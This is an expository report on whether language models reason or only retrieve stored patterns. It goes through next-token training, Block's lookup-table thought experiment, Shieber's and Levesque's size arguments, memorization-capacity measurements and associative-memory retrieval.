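# Retrieval, Prediction and Understanding: Can a System Built on Stored Patterns Reason About the Present?

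## The question, and how a language model works

A system can answer a question by finding a similar stored case and returning its answer, or by working out what is true in the case at hand. Suppose a widow writes to a pensions office to ask whether her payments will continue if she moves abroad. One clerk remembers a similar letter, finds last year's reply in the file and copies it. Another notes the country and the date of the move, checks them against the rule and works out a reply. Both may write that the payments will continue, and nobody could tell from that sentence alone which method each clerk used. The difference becomes visible when the widow names a country that no earlier letter mentioned, or when the rule has changed since last year's reply.

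Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on a large part of what people have written and produce text in reply to text. The dispute over whether such a system can reason or only retrieve stored patterns is older than these programs. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) take as their null hypothesis that a language model is the machine Ned Block imagined in 1981, which converses by looking up stored replies, and they consider whether evidence can overturn it.

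### Three questions that people run together

The first question is whether the system retrieves or computes its reply to the letter. The second is whether its symbols are connected to the things they are about, a connection philosophers call grounding. The clerk's word "payments", for example, is about money that arrives in somebody's bank account. The third is whether the system's answer depends on how things are now. A clerk who reasons correctly from a rulebook that parliament replaced in January will still give the widow the wrong answer.

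Simple devices show that computing an answer, being about something and responding to the present are separate properties. A pocket calculator computes, since it doesn't store a list of all possible sums, but its digits stand for euros or apples only because a person uses them that way, and its answers don't depend on the date. A printed railway timetable works by retrieval, with the traveller finding the row and reading off the time. Its entries are about real trains, but they are wrong on the day of a strike. A thermostat responds to the current room temperature but computes almost nothing. So evidence that a language model computes its answers would not settle whether its words are about anything, and a model with a live news feed might still only match today's story to an old one.

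In this report, retrieval means producing an answer by finding stored material that matches the input, exactly or approximately. Reasoning means reaching an answer through steps that depend on the details of the present case and would change if those details changed. Understanding means grasping a subject well enough to explain, apply and adapt what one knows. All three terms have rival definitions, and the border between retrieval and reasoning is not sharp. A clerk who copies last year's reply but changes the name and the date has done a little of both. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning more strictly, as a search in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on the results of earlier steps. It distinguishes this from memorization, which reproduces a sequence almost token for token, and from a middle category of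 learned associations that still hold when the wording changes.

### Tokens, weights and the training objective

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner give the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The splits don't always make sense to a reader. GPT-3 treated the number 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41", which partly explains why early models were poor at long sums.

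The simplest language model fits on a sheet of paper. *LLMs Unplugged* (2026), a set of teaching materials from the Australian National University, has learners fill in a grid with counts of how often each word follows each other word in a text. To generate new text, the learner picks a starting word, rolls dice weighted by the counts in its row, writes down the word that comes up and repeats the process from that word's row. The grid is a lookup table, a list that pairs every possible input with a stored output, and it uses only the current word to choose the next. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the combinatorial explosion that occurs when tables use more context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table that uses the previous ten tokens needs about 10⁴⁷ rows, and almost all of them would stay empty because nobody has ever written those sequences.

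Modern models replace the table with a calculation. A neural network turns the preceding tokens into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of simple units to produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The strengths of the connections between the units, called weights, determine these probabilities and hold everything the model has learned. Millière and Buckner put the number of trainable weights at between ten billion and a trillion.

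The weights start out random. During training, software feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its probabilities with the token that really came next, and nudges the weights so that this token would have received a little more probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The quantity that training drives down, the loss, is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of tokens in the text, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it after the tokens before it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like", and one looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". If that was 0.5, the token adds −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, to the sum; if it was 0.05, the token adds about 3.00. Doing this for each token and averaging gives the loss.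 No model can bring it to zero on ordinary text, since the writer might just as well have gone on with "tea".

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has released this number for its models, measured on code that it kept out of their training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are averages of natural logarithms over tokens, as Raschka explains them, the typical probability on the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. That looks like a small change for such a large difference in ability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss has dropped about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

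### Feedback and checkable tasks

Training a model to predict text in this way, which developers call pre-training, produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it is given. If given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. It has no built-in tendency to produce a true or useful continuation rather than a merely likely one.

Developers therefore train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Millière and Buckner describe it, people rank several of the model's replies to the same prompt. A second model learns from the rankings to score replies, and developers use the scores to adjust the language model's weights. A newer method needs no human ranking when a computer can check the result. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a coding task, a program tests the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to answers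 that passed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists such techniques, along with extra computing when the model is used, among the main sources of recent gains.

Raschka's account, in which pre-training gives the model knowledge and the later stages let the model use it, may be too simple. Training on tasks with checkable results rewards a whole attempt if its result is correct, whether or not any person would have written it that way. Researchers still disagree about how far this adds new procedures and how far it only makes old ones more reliable. Either way, after such training the model's probabilities are no longer estimates of what a human author would write next.

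### What reaches the model in use

The user gives the model a context, which includes the question, any documents and the conversation so far. The model computes probabilities for the next token. Software then picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the calculation again. Products add more software around the model, called a harness, which can keep notes for the model, run a web search or a calculator when the model's output contains a request for one, and add the results to the context. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish between a model such as GPT-5 and a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface and web access.

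The context also includes what the model has already written. The model produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation per token. Nwadike and colleagues argue that one pass therefore cannot carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. Writing intermediate steps gets around this limit, because each step becomes input for the next pass. In an idealized setting, a model that may write enough steps can imitate any computation of that length. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that doesn't write out steps answers "sugar cube" and then finds a justification for every line, while one that does tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares each with the clues, and favours the coffee beans.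 Written steps don't prove that a system is reasoning, though, because it could copy a worked calculation from stored text as easily as a finished reply.

The weights don't change during any of this. Millière and Buckner call them "frozen" once training is over. The probabilities depend only on the weights and the context, so the same context gives the same probabilities on Tuesday as on Monday, whatever happened overnight. The training data end at a date called the training cutoff, and the weights can't reflect anything that happened later. Any information about the present, including today's date, has to come from the context. Developers do release updated models and connect existing ones to databases of recent facts, but between updates, new information can reach a model only through its context.

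Updating a language model's weights as new facts arrive tends to damage what it has already learned. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained small models on twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal named Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% correctly when the training had only repeated each fact, and 46% when it had put each fact in 24 different ways, with questions and consequences. An unaltered model given the relevant fact in its prompt scored 91%, although under looser grading that also accepted answers that stated the fact without using it. Many of the facts contradicted common knowledge, which probably made them harder to retain than ordinary news would be.

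The same experiment makes the working sense of understanding concrete. Right after the repetitive training, the models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under the loose grading than under the strict one. They would often recite that Zorvathine melts in the cold but fail to conclude that a Zorvathine flask would not hold liquid nitrogen. Training on varied examples cut the gap to 3 or 4 points.

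In some research systems, the weights do change during use. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes tests in which a model updates some of its weights while it reads a long document in chunks, then answers with only the last part of the document in view. The new information still arrives as text, but the model can retain it in its weights after the text is out of view.

### "It only predicts the next word"

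The phrase accurately describes pre-training. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes as its opponent, calls it "an engineering fact" about what these models do, and adds that next-token prediction has turned out to be enough for solving unseen reasoning problems. The word "only" causes trouble, because describing what a system has to produce doesn't explain how it produces it. The dice-and-grid model and a mathematician finishing a colleague's sentence both predict the next word, but the model does it from a table. Millière and Buckner call inferring how a system works from what it has to produce the Redescription Fallacy, and compare it to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings.

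In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel cut off on the last page, just before the detective names the culprit. The next word is a name. Sutskever argued that a system that predicts this word really well must have grasped something significant about the novel. He granted that understanding is a nebulous notion, whereas anyone can measure whether the guess is right.

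The argument is good as far as it goes, but it depends on the words "really well". A novel runs to perhaps 100,000 tokens, and the culprit's name at that point is one of them. A model that raises its probability for the name from 20% to 90% improves its average loss over the book by about 0.000015. Training reduces average loss, so it does little to improve the prediction of that one word unless the same skill, keeping track of who was where and who knew what, also improves predictions on thousands of other pages and in thousands of other books, which it may. There are also easier ways to predict the name. The model may have seen a plot summary in training, or it may favour the least suspicious character because such books tend to end that way.

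Plain copying cannot account for all of the success. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) tested three Qwen3 models on news articles and a papal encyclical from 2026, which appeared about a year after the models' release. Greene measured loss as the number of bits each text would take up if compressed using the model's predictions, excluding the size of the model itself. The standard program gzip needed 3.03 bits for each byte of news, while the smallest model needed 0.80 and the largest 0.60. The weights cannot have contained copies of those articles, but they can contain phrases and stock patterns that are common in news. The result therefore counts against exact lookup but leaves approximate matching as a possible explanation.

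The training task also doesn't guarantee that a model learns the procedure a problem requires. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) presents a planning-like task on which a next-token predictor fails even after training on many examples of the same kind. During training, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, so it can learn to work out each step from the previous one without learning how to choose the first.

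Grzankowski and colleagues object to "only" on different grounds. They argue that a model that developers have optimized to answer questions has become a question answerer, just as Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to improve it as a toy. This seems right about what the system is for, but it doesn't explain how the model produces its answers. A clerk promoted to adviser may still copy answers from the file. To learn how a model arrives at the culprit's name, one would have to change the evidence in the novel, for instance by moving the muddy boots from the gardener's shed to the doctor's hallway and adjusting whatever depends on them, then see whether the probability shifts from the gardener to the doctor.

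## A machine that only looks up answers

A clerk who answers pension letters by copying old replies fails when a widow names a country that no earlier letter mentioned. If the file held a good reply to every possible letter, the clerk would never make a mistake or need to know anything about pensions. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine like this to test whether giving good answers is enough for intelligence.

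Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, had already mentioned the idea in 1956. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes their description of a machine with a dictionary of responses to all possible inputs. Such a machine would pass the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, but it "does not reflect our usual intuitive concept of thinking". *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) notes that Shannon and McCarthy believed a definition of thinking has to involve how a machine arrives at its responses. Block came to the same view and gave a full argument for it.

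### How the machine works

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block begins with every string of sentences that people could type, one after another, in an hour or less. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so the set is finite, though enormous. Most of the strings are gibberish, so Block keeps only those that read as conversations in which at least one party always says something sensible. The standard is loose, since a nonsensical reply counts as sensible if the judge has just asked for nonsense. A large, clever, well-funded team writes out these conversations and records them on tape. To make the replies convincing, the team might answer everything as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

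The judge types a sentence, A. The machine searches the tape for conversations that begin with A, picks one of them at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine searches for conversations that begin with A, then B, then C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. This goes on until the hour is up, and the machine does nothing with the words except compare them with the tape.

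The machine appears to have a memory because it searches its recordings for the whole conversation so far. If the judge gives the name Pradeep and asks for it again forty sentences later, the machine types "Pradeep", because that is the reply in every recording that begins with the same conversation. Other recordings cover judges with other names. The dice-and-grid language model uses only the current word, so its text becomes incoherent almost at once.

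Block also describes a version that stores a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening, then one reply to each thing the judge could type after that, and so on. The machine keeps its place in the tree and moves along one branch at each turn. This avoids storing the same opening many times. Two judges who type exactly the same things get exactly the same replies, which they could discover by comparing their conversations.

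### What Block concludes

Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". It can reply sensibly to whatever the judge types, so the ability to reply sensibly can't be enough for intelligence, by which Block means having thought or reason at all. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

The doctrine doesn't require a machine to work as people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychology differs greatly from ours. He writes that it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He rules out one kind of processing and leaves the rest open. He says the string-searching machine lacks "richness", which perhaps has to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, and that he wishes he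 could say more. He points out that one can reject a definition of life under which paper clips are alive without having a better one. That is a fair defense when refuting a definition, but the argument is hard to apply to any machine more complicated than his own, because he gives no way to tell how much richness is enough.

Block denies that his argument rules out intelligence in every machine that has programmers. He answers that designers can build mechanisms for learning and solving problems that produce results the designers never thought of. The intelligence of such a machine would be its own, as a child's is, whatever the parents did to produce it. But if the string-searching machine makes a pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun as a reply to that same conversation.

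Another complaint is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", a word people ordinarily apply on the strength of what someone says and does. His reply is a story about Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and plays brilliantly against both. Jones simply copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Anyone who finds this out will stop taking the games as evidence of genius, and won't have changed the meaning of any word by doing so. (The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that the story was true.)

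Block considers the machine unintelligent because its processing is so elementary. The chess story suggests a different reason, that the machine echoes other people's intelligence, but Block says in a footnote that it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it and no programmer had ever existed. So for Block, the history of the table can't settle whether the machine is intelligent.

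Daniel Dennett proposed amending the definition so that intelligence is the ability to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block thinks this concedes his point, since the new definition includes a condition on the machine's internal workings. He also doubts that people would meet that condition, because human brains may only postpone the exponential growth long enough for practical purposes. He answers those who want a test with no time limit by pointing out that people are mortal and couldn't pass it either.

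### Questions about the present

If the team finished the recordings last year, the machine can't say anything apt about this morning's news. Block considers this objection, using the example of a question about the latest events in the Middle East, and gives two replies. A system can be intelligent without knowing current events, so the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. They could also reprogram the machine periodically, which would be much harder.

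Reprogramming the machine would be harder than it sounds, because a change of prime minister affects every branch on which the judge might bring up politics. McDermott complains that Block hasn't thought through this difficulty, and remarks that a team of ordinary size would take so long to write the tree that it would be thousands of years out of date when finished.

The Crusoe reply answers the objection as Block states it, because someone who has missed the news can still think well. But a judge can also ask about the conversation itself. The machine can handle questions about what the judge typed earlier, because it searches on that text, but the text doesn't record how long the judge took to type it. McDermott imagines a judge who types "Mary had a little lamb" twice, once slowly and once quickly, and asks which was which. Or the judge might wait ten minutes between two sentences and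 then ask whether there has just been a long pause. The machine could estimate the length of an ordinary conversation from the number of sentences, but the text doesn't show this pause. McDermott also notes that a judge could ask the participants to describe where they are sitting.

Robinson Crusoe could answer all of these questions. He doesn't know who is king, but he knows whether it is raining on his island and whether his visitor has been silent for the last ten minutes. His ignorance of the news is a gap in what he has learned, whereas a machine that receives only text cannot perceive what is happening around it. The reply about Crusoe therefore doesn't cover these questions unless the person is also cut off from the present. McDermott does roughly this by putting the human participant in a small, dull, quiet room and having the judge's typing arrive in one piece, without its timing.

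Block has a better answer elsewhere in the paper, although he doesn't connect it with this objection. He argues that a creature would be no less intelligent if its senses could deliver only a finite number of distinguishable signals. Programmers could in principle list those signals just as they list sentences. The machine would then look up each combination of the judge's words, the pauses between them and the light from the window, and find a suitable reply on its tape. McDermott says that adding the timing of the judge's typing alone would increase the number of cases beyond imagining, but the size of the list doesn't affect the logic of Block's argument.

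The extended machine can answer correctly about the present only if it receives information about the pause, and a table can use that information as well as any other mechanism can. The same applies to a language model given today's date in its context. A correct answer about the present therefore doesn't prove that a system reasons, and a wrong one may show only that the system lacked the information. Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), mentions an objection by Savova and Peshkin that nobody could fix the table in advance, because the right entries depend on the natural, social and cultural environment. The objection is correct for a machine that receives only words. If the machine also receives signals from its environment, the entries can stay fixed, but the table must be even larger.

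### How long a table could last

Block knew that the machine was impossibly large. He took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, allowed a hundred sentences to the hour and got 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. McDermott's count for the tree is larger. He limits the judge to 500 characters at a time and mostly to common words, which leaves about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at each turn, and he puts an hour of fifty exchanges at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. (Fifty factors of 10³⁶⁷ would make 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, but nothing depends on the difference.)

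One can also turn the question round and ask how long a conversation a physically possible table could sustain. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, works this out. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, or five bits per word, which means that the next word is on average about as uncertain as a choice among 32 equally likely words. At 200 words a minute, speech carries 5 × 200 / 60, or about 16.7 bits a second. The number of different conversations that could have taken place after t seconds is then about

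N(t) = 2^(16.7 t)

This number doubles about 17 times a second, so each further second multiplies it by roughly 100,000. If the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each conversation, which is generous, a memory of S bits lasts for

t = log₂ S / 16.7 seconds

Shieber then gives the machine far more memory than anyone could build. He fills a sphere the size of the universe with one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres on each side. The sphere holds about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits, enough for a conversation of 36.6 seconds. But most of this memory is useless, because a signal from more than 36.6 light-seconds away would not arrive before the conversation ended. A sphere of that radius holds enough for only 27.2 seconds. This shrinks the usable radius again, and after another round or two the limit settles at 27.1 seconds, or about ninety words, and no longer depends on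 the age or size of the universe.

| Memory | Storage density | Longest conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Universe-sized, ignoring signal travel | one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| As large as signal travel allows | one bit per Planck volume | 27.1 seconds |
| Radius of the Earth | one bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| Radius of one mile | one bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
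| Radius of one mile | a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The time the machine could last depends on the logarithm of its memory, so even large errors in the memory estimate hardly affect it. A universe ten times as old would add 0.6 seconds to the top figure. Shieber's calculation uses 1.6 × 10³⁵ Planck lengths per metre instead of the correct figure of about 6.2 × 10³⁴, which makes the memory about eighteen times too large but changes the result by only a quarter of a second. Counting only the judge's words makes a larger difference, because only those words create new branches in Block's tree. If each side talks half the time, the machine could last about twice as long, or a little under a minute, which is still far short of the hour Block wanted.

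A judge can't tell from one conversation how much a machine has stored, because any one conversation fits in a tiny file. A machine with too little memory for every conversation could store some of them and pass if the judge happened to pick one. Shieber's 2007 paper addresses this with the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which repeated random questions make it ever less likely that someone without the ability in question is succeeding by luck. Suppose judges run k tests, choosing what they type at random from everything they could type, and the machine does well in at least three quarters of them. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability of this result is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 after a hundred tests and 1 in 10²⁷ after a thousand. Real judges don't choose at random, though. They say hello and ask about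 the weather, so a table of popular conversations would do better against them than these probabilities suggest.

In the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber argues that a memorizing machine could keep up a conversation for only a few seconds, which is too short to count as a Turing test. Block had suggested that such a machine might be physically possible if matter were infinitely divisible somewhere, because its tapes could then fit in a space the size of a human head. Shieber answers that, according to work in quantum gravity, the surface area of a region limits the information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. Under that limit, the machine could converse for about 18 seconds.

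Block's main defence doesn't depend on physics, though. If somebody says that intelligence is just the ability to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that ability refutes the claim even if it is only conceivable. Shieber grants this, but his abstract calls the memorizing-machine objection to the Turing test invalid. He is right if the test is meant to provide evidence about machines that exist, because a judge who has talked to something for an hour can be almost certain that it isn't a complete table.

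### Learning to add from a book

Levesque makes the same point about size with arithmetic, where one can see exactly what replaces the table. He argues against John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese writes good Chinese replies by following a book. In Levesque's version, a person who doesn't know how to add has to add twenty ten-digit numbers.

Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person goes to the chapter given by the first number, then the section given by the second, and so on until they reach the page where the sum is printed. Nobody would say that this person is adding. But Book A needs 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even if the universe had 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, Levesque's generous figure, each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Keeping only part of the book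 doesn't help, because with 10²⁰ entries, the chance that it includes a random list of twenty numbers is 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits. It also has instructions for using the table to add a digit to a running total, repeating this down a column of twenty digits, and working through the columns from right to left. If the rightmost column comes to 97, the person writes 7 and carries 9 into the next column. Levesque argues that someone who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even if nobody has told them it's called adding.

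Book B also consists largely of lookups. By its instructions, one sum takes 600 of them in a table of a hundred cells. It differs from Book A because each lookup depends on the result of the one before, and the person assembles the results into a sum that appears nowhere in the book. Levesque shows that the size of the table doesn't determine whether the reader is adding. He describes a Book C, with a gigantic table for pairs of ten-digit numbers and instructions for carrying, and argues that its reader is adding too, in base ten billion instead of base ten. Yet if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the reader could find each answer in that table in a single step, and would not have learned to add. Levesque explains that we credit people with knowing addition when their procedure extends easily to other lists. Book B needs perhaps one more page to handle lists of any length,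 whereas Book A can't be extended at all.

Levesque infers from this that there is no way to fake Chinese either, because conversation is more complicated than a sum. This step is less reliable than the rest of the argument. A system doing arithmetic must either find the exact entry or do the calculation, because the stored answer to a similar sum is wrong. In conversation, a stored reply to a similar remark is often acceptable.

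### A table made from a mind

McDermott accepts, for the sake of argument, that Block's machine could exist at its full size, but he denies that Block or anyone else has shown it to be mindless.

He first objects to having people write the table. If an actor answers the judge live, as Aunt Bertha, the judge is obviously talking to the actor. A vast crowd of actors could instead work one turn ahead, each recording a reply to one thing the judge might type next, and the judge would receive whichever recording fits. They could then work two turns ahead, then three, until they had recorded the entire hour before it started. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to actors and starts talking to a machine. Block had contrasted his machine with a two-way radio because the person at the other end of a radio hears the question and the programmers never do, but McDermott thinks this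 difference is only a longer delay.

So he obtains the table another way. Suppose cognitive science succeeds and somebody writes a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. The program stores beliefs and runs a loop in which it reads the judge's sentence, works out a reply from the beliefs, types it and updates the beliefs. McDermott then rewrites the program in steps that leave its behaviour unchanged, much as a compiler does to make a program run faster. Where the program waits for a sentence, he puts a separate branch for every sentence the judge could type. The sentence is known within each branch, so the compiler can work out the reply and the new beliefs in advance and replace the calculation with the finished reply. It does the same for each later turn until every branch covers the whole hour.

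By the end, the program no longer has a store of beliefs. Where it once held the fact that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb, the word "Herb" now appears in each of the countless branches where a judge asks for his name. The program has become a list of instructions saying that if the judge has typed this and then this, the machine should type that. This is Block's table, and no person composed the replies. McDermott finds no step at which the intelligence could plausibly have disappeared, and concludes that if the original program had mental states, so does the table.

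That conclusion is too strong. The argument for it has the form of the puzzle about the heap of sand, in which no single grain makes the difference, yet removing enough of them leaves no heap. The compiler is also a problem, because it can only work out the reply in every branch by carrying out Aunt Bertha's reasoning for every conversation she could have. If running the model amounts to thinking, then a great deal of thinking goes on during the compilation, and the table is a recording of it. McDermott calls the transformations "perfectly mindless", but they seem to play the same role as the crowd of actors, whose table he had disqualified for being a recording.

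His more cautious conclusion still holds, that one can't dismiss the table as mindless just by describing how it works. Block would say that a table with this history is no better than one that arose by accident, because all that happens when the judge asks a question is a search. McDermott would say that the search is a faster way of running the same program. Neither can use his claim as an argument against the other, because they disagree about whether thinking has to take place when the answer is given. Under this report's working definition, reasoning requires steps that depend on the present case, so the table retrieves its answer and the reasoning took place earlier. McDermott could reject that definition, since it is a choice about how to use a word.

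### What this tells us about machines that exist

Shieber's formula can be used to test whether a language model could be Block's machine. A trillion weights of sixteen bits each hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If all of those bits went into a table of conversations, at one bit per conversation, the table would cover conversations of up to 2.6 seconds, or about nine words. Ten times as many weights would add a fifth of a second. How much a model actually stores has to be measured, but it can't store more than its weights can hold, and models keep up sensible conversations for hours. Millière and Buckner's starting hypothesis, that a language model is Block's machine, is therefore false if taken literally.

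Block anticipated a looser version, suggesting that a machine might do as well as most people with "a relatively small number of trees plus a bag of tricks". He means the tricks of Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might respond with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. McDermott won't allow any tricks, and the judge called Pradeep shows why. A programmer could save a huge amount of space by having the machine store whatever name the judge gives and insert it later, so that one tree serves for Pradeep, Fred and Michio. This is a very small trick, but the machine now uses a detail of the present conversation to produce a sentence that nobody recorded. With enough devices like this, the table becomes an ordinary program, and whether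 to call them tricks or methods depends on how general they are.

The limits on size show that any machine that talks for an hour must do some of this, but not which devices it uses. It might work out what follows from the judge's words, or it might find the nearest stored case and change the names. A letter written for somebody who moved to Spain could serve the widow who is moving to Portugal well, except where the rules for the two countries differ.

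## How a language model stores patterns and matches them

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that language models answer every question by adapting similar text they have absorbed, and calls this "universal approximate retrieval". While a database returns a record exactly as entered, a language model, on this account, rebuilds a likely continuation word by word. It can't guarantee to return any stored answer intact, and it readily mixes pieces of several. Kambhampati considers this the source of both its inventiveness and its false statements.

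He accepts that approximate retrieval often gives the right answer. One of his examples is the job-interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first candidates asked this had to think. Now a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions, and a language model's training data include many such lists.

If a model finds answers by their similarity to text it has seen, it should fail when the words are unfamiliar, even if the underlying problem is the same. Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested this with Blocks World, a standard exercise in which a robot hand moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another. The group kept the problems but gave the objects and actions unrelated names, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly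 and Valmeekam (2025) report that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems with the ordinary names and 1 with the new ones, while Llama 3.1 fell from 376 to 5. But o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, fell from 587 to 317.

The prediction was almost entirely right for the older kind of model but only about half right for o1-preview. How to interpret those 317 solutions depends on how much a model can store and what it can treat as similar.

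### How much the weights can hold

When a model reproduces a sentence from its training data, the sentence alone isn't enough to tell whether the model stored it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that contains a request for the value of 2¹⁰⁰ and the 31-digit answer. A model that gives the right digits may have stored them or may have calculated them by multiplying.

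They separate the two by counting the bits needed to encode a text with a model's predictions, as Greene did. Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model, which represents what anyone could know about texts of that kind in general. The memorization of a text x is

mem(x) = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model)

where H is the number of bits needed to encode x with the help of the models named. If the trained model shortens the encoding beyond what the reference model achieves, it must hold information about that particular text. They count the rest of what it has learned about the text as generalization.

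One experiment measured how much a model can memorize by training small models on data that left nothing to generalize. The data consisted of sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carried exactly 11 bits, each sequence carried 704, and no sequence helped to predict another. The models memorized small collections of these sequences completely. Beyond a certain collection size, the total number of memorized bits stopped rising. This maximum grew in proportion to the number of parameters (the weights), at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

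The models in this experiment had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to commercial models is a long extrapolation. The figure is also a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to pack the data. But storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the bits in a weight evidently don't store data.

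If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for larger models, a model with a billion parameters can hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. Morris and colleagues estimate that 15 trillion tokens of text take up about 7 terabytes, which is 3.7 bits per token. Good compression would give about the same size, if a token averages four characters and English has one bit of information per character. At that rate, a trillion tokens take up about 470 gigabytes, and the model can hold about a thousandth of that. Even if training could use all sixteen bits of every weight, the model would hold less than half of one percent of the text.

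The ratio is even smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a case Morris and colleagues mention. That model can store one bit per 520 tokens, or roughly one bit per page, which is enough to record the answer to a single yes-or-no question about the page. This calculation rules out a complete file of the conversations and letters people have actually written, just as the size argument against Block's machine ruled out a table of all possible conversations.

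The model therefore has to compress, keeping what many pages share, such as spelling, grammar and the fact that letters to a pensions office usually quote a reference number, and losing most of what is specific to one page. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real web text, the models memorized individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and their predictions of unseen text began to improve only then. The paper connects this change with the delayed generalization known as grokking. With the largest collections, a model given the first 32 tokens of a training passage completed it no more often than it completed passages it had never seen.

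Larger models, too, retained less about individual examples as their training data grew. Morris and colleagues tried to tell from a model's loss whether an example had been in its training data. On a scale where random guessing scores 50, their test scored 96 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 19 million examples, and 55 for a model of the same size trained on 171 million.

These results come from deduplicated data. The web is full of duplicates, and training can divide a model's capacity unevenly among pages. At five bits per word, a 500-word page takes 2,500 bits, the capacity of about 700 parameters. If that page occurs ten thousand times in the training data, storing it reduces the loss on every copy, so it helps far more than storing a page that occurs once. A model can therefore hold standard licences, well-known speeches and famous poems word for word while keeping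 almost nothing specific to most other pages.

### Matching by similarity

An associative memory retrieves a stored pattern when given a damaged or partial version of it. John Hopfield described a network that does this in 1982, using patterns of binary values. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, extended the idea to patterns made of any numbers, with the rule

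new = X softmax(β Xᵀ query)

The columns of X are the stored patterns, and the formula is evaluated from right to left. Xᵀ query scores each pattern's similarity to the query by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the products. Multiplying by β widens or narrows the differences between the scores. Softmax then raises e to each scaled score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying X by these weights mixes the stored patterns in those proportions.

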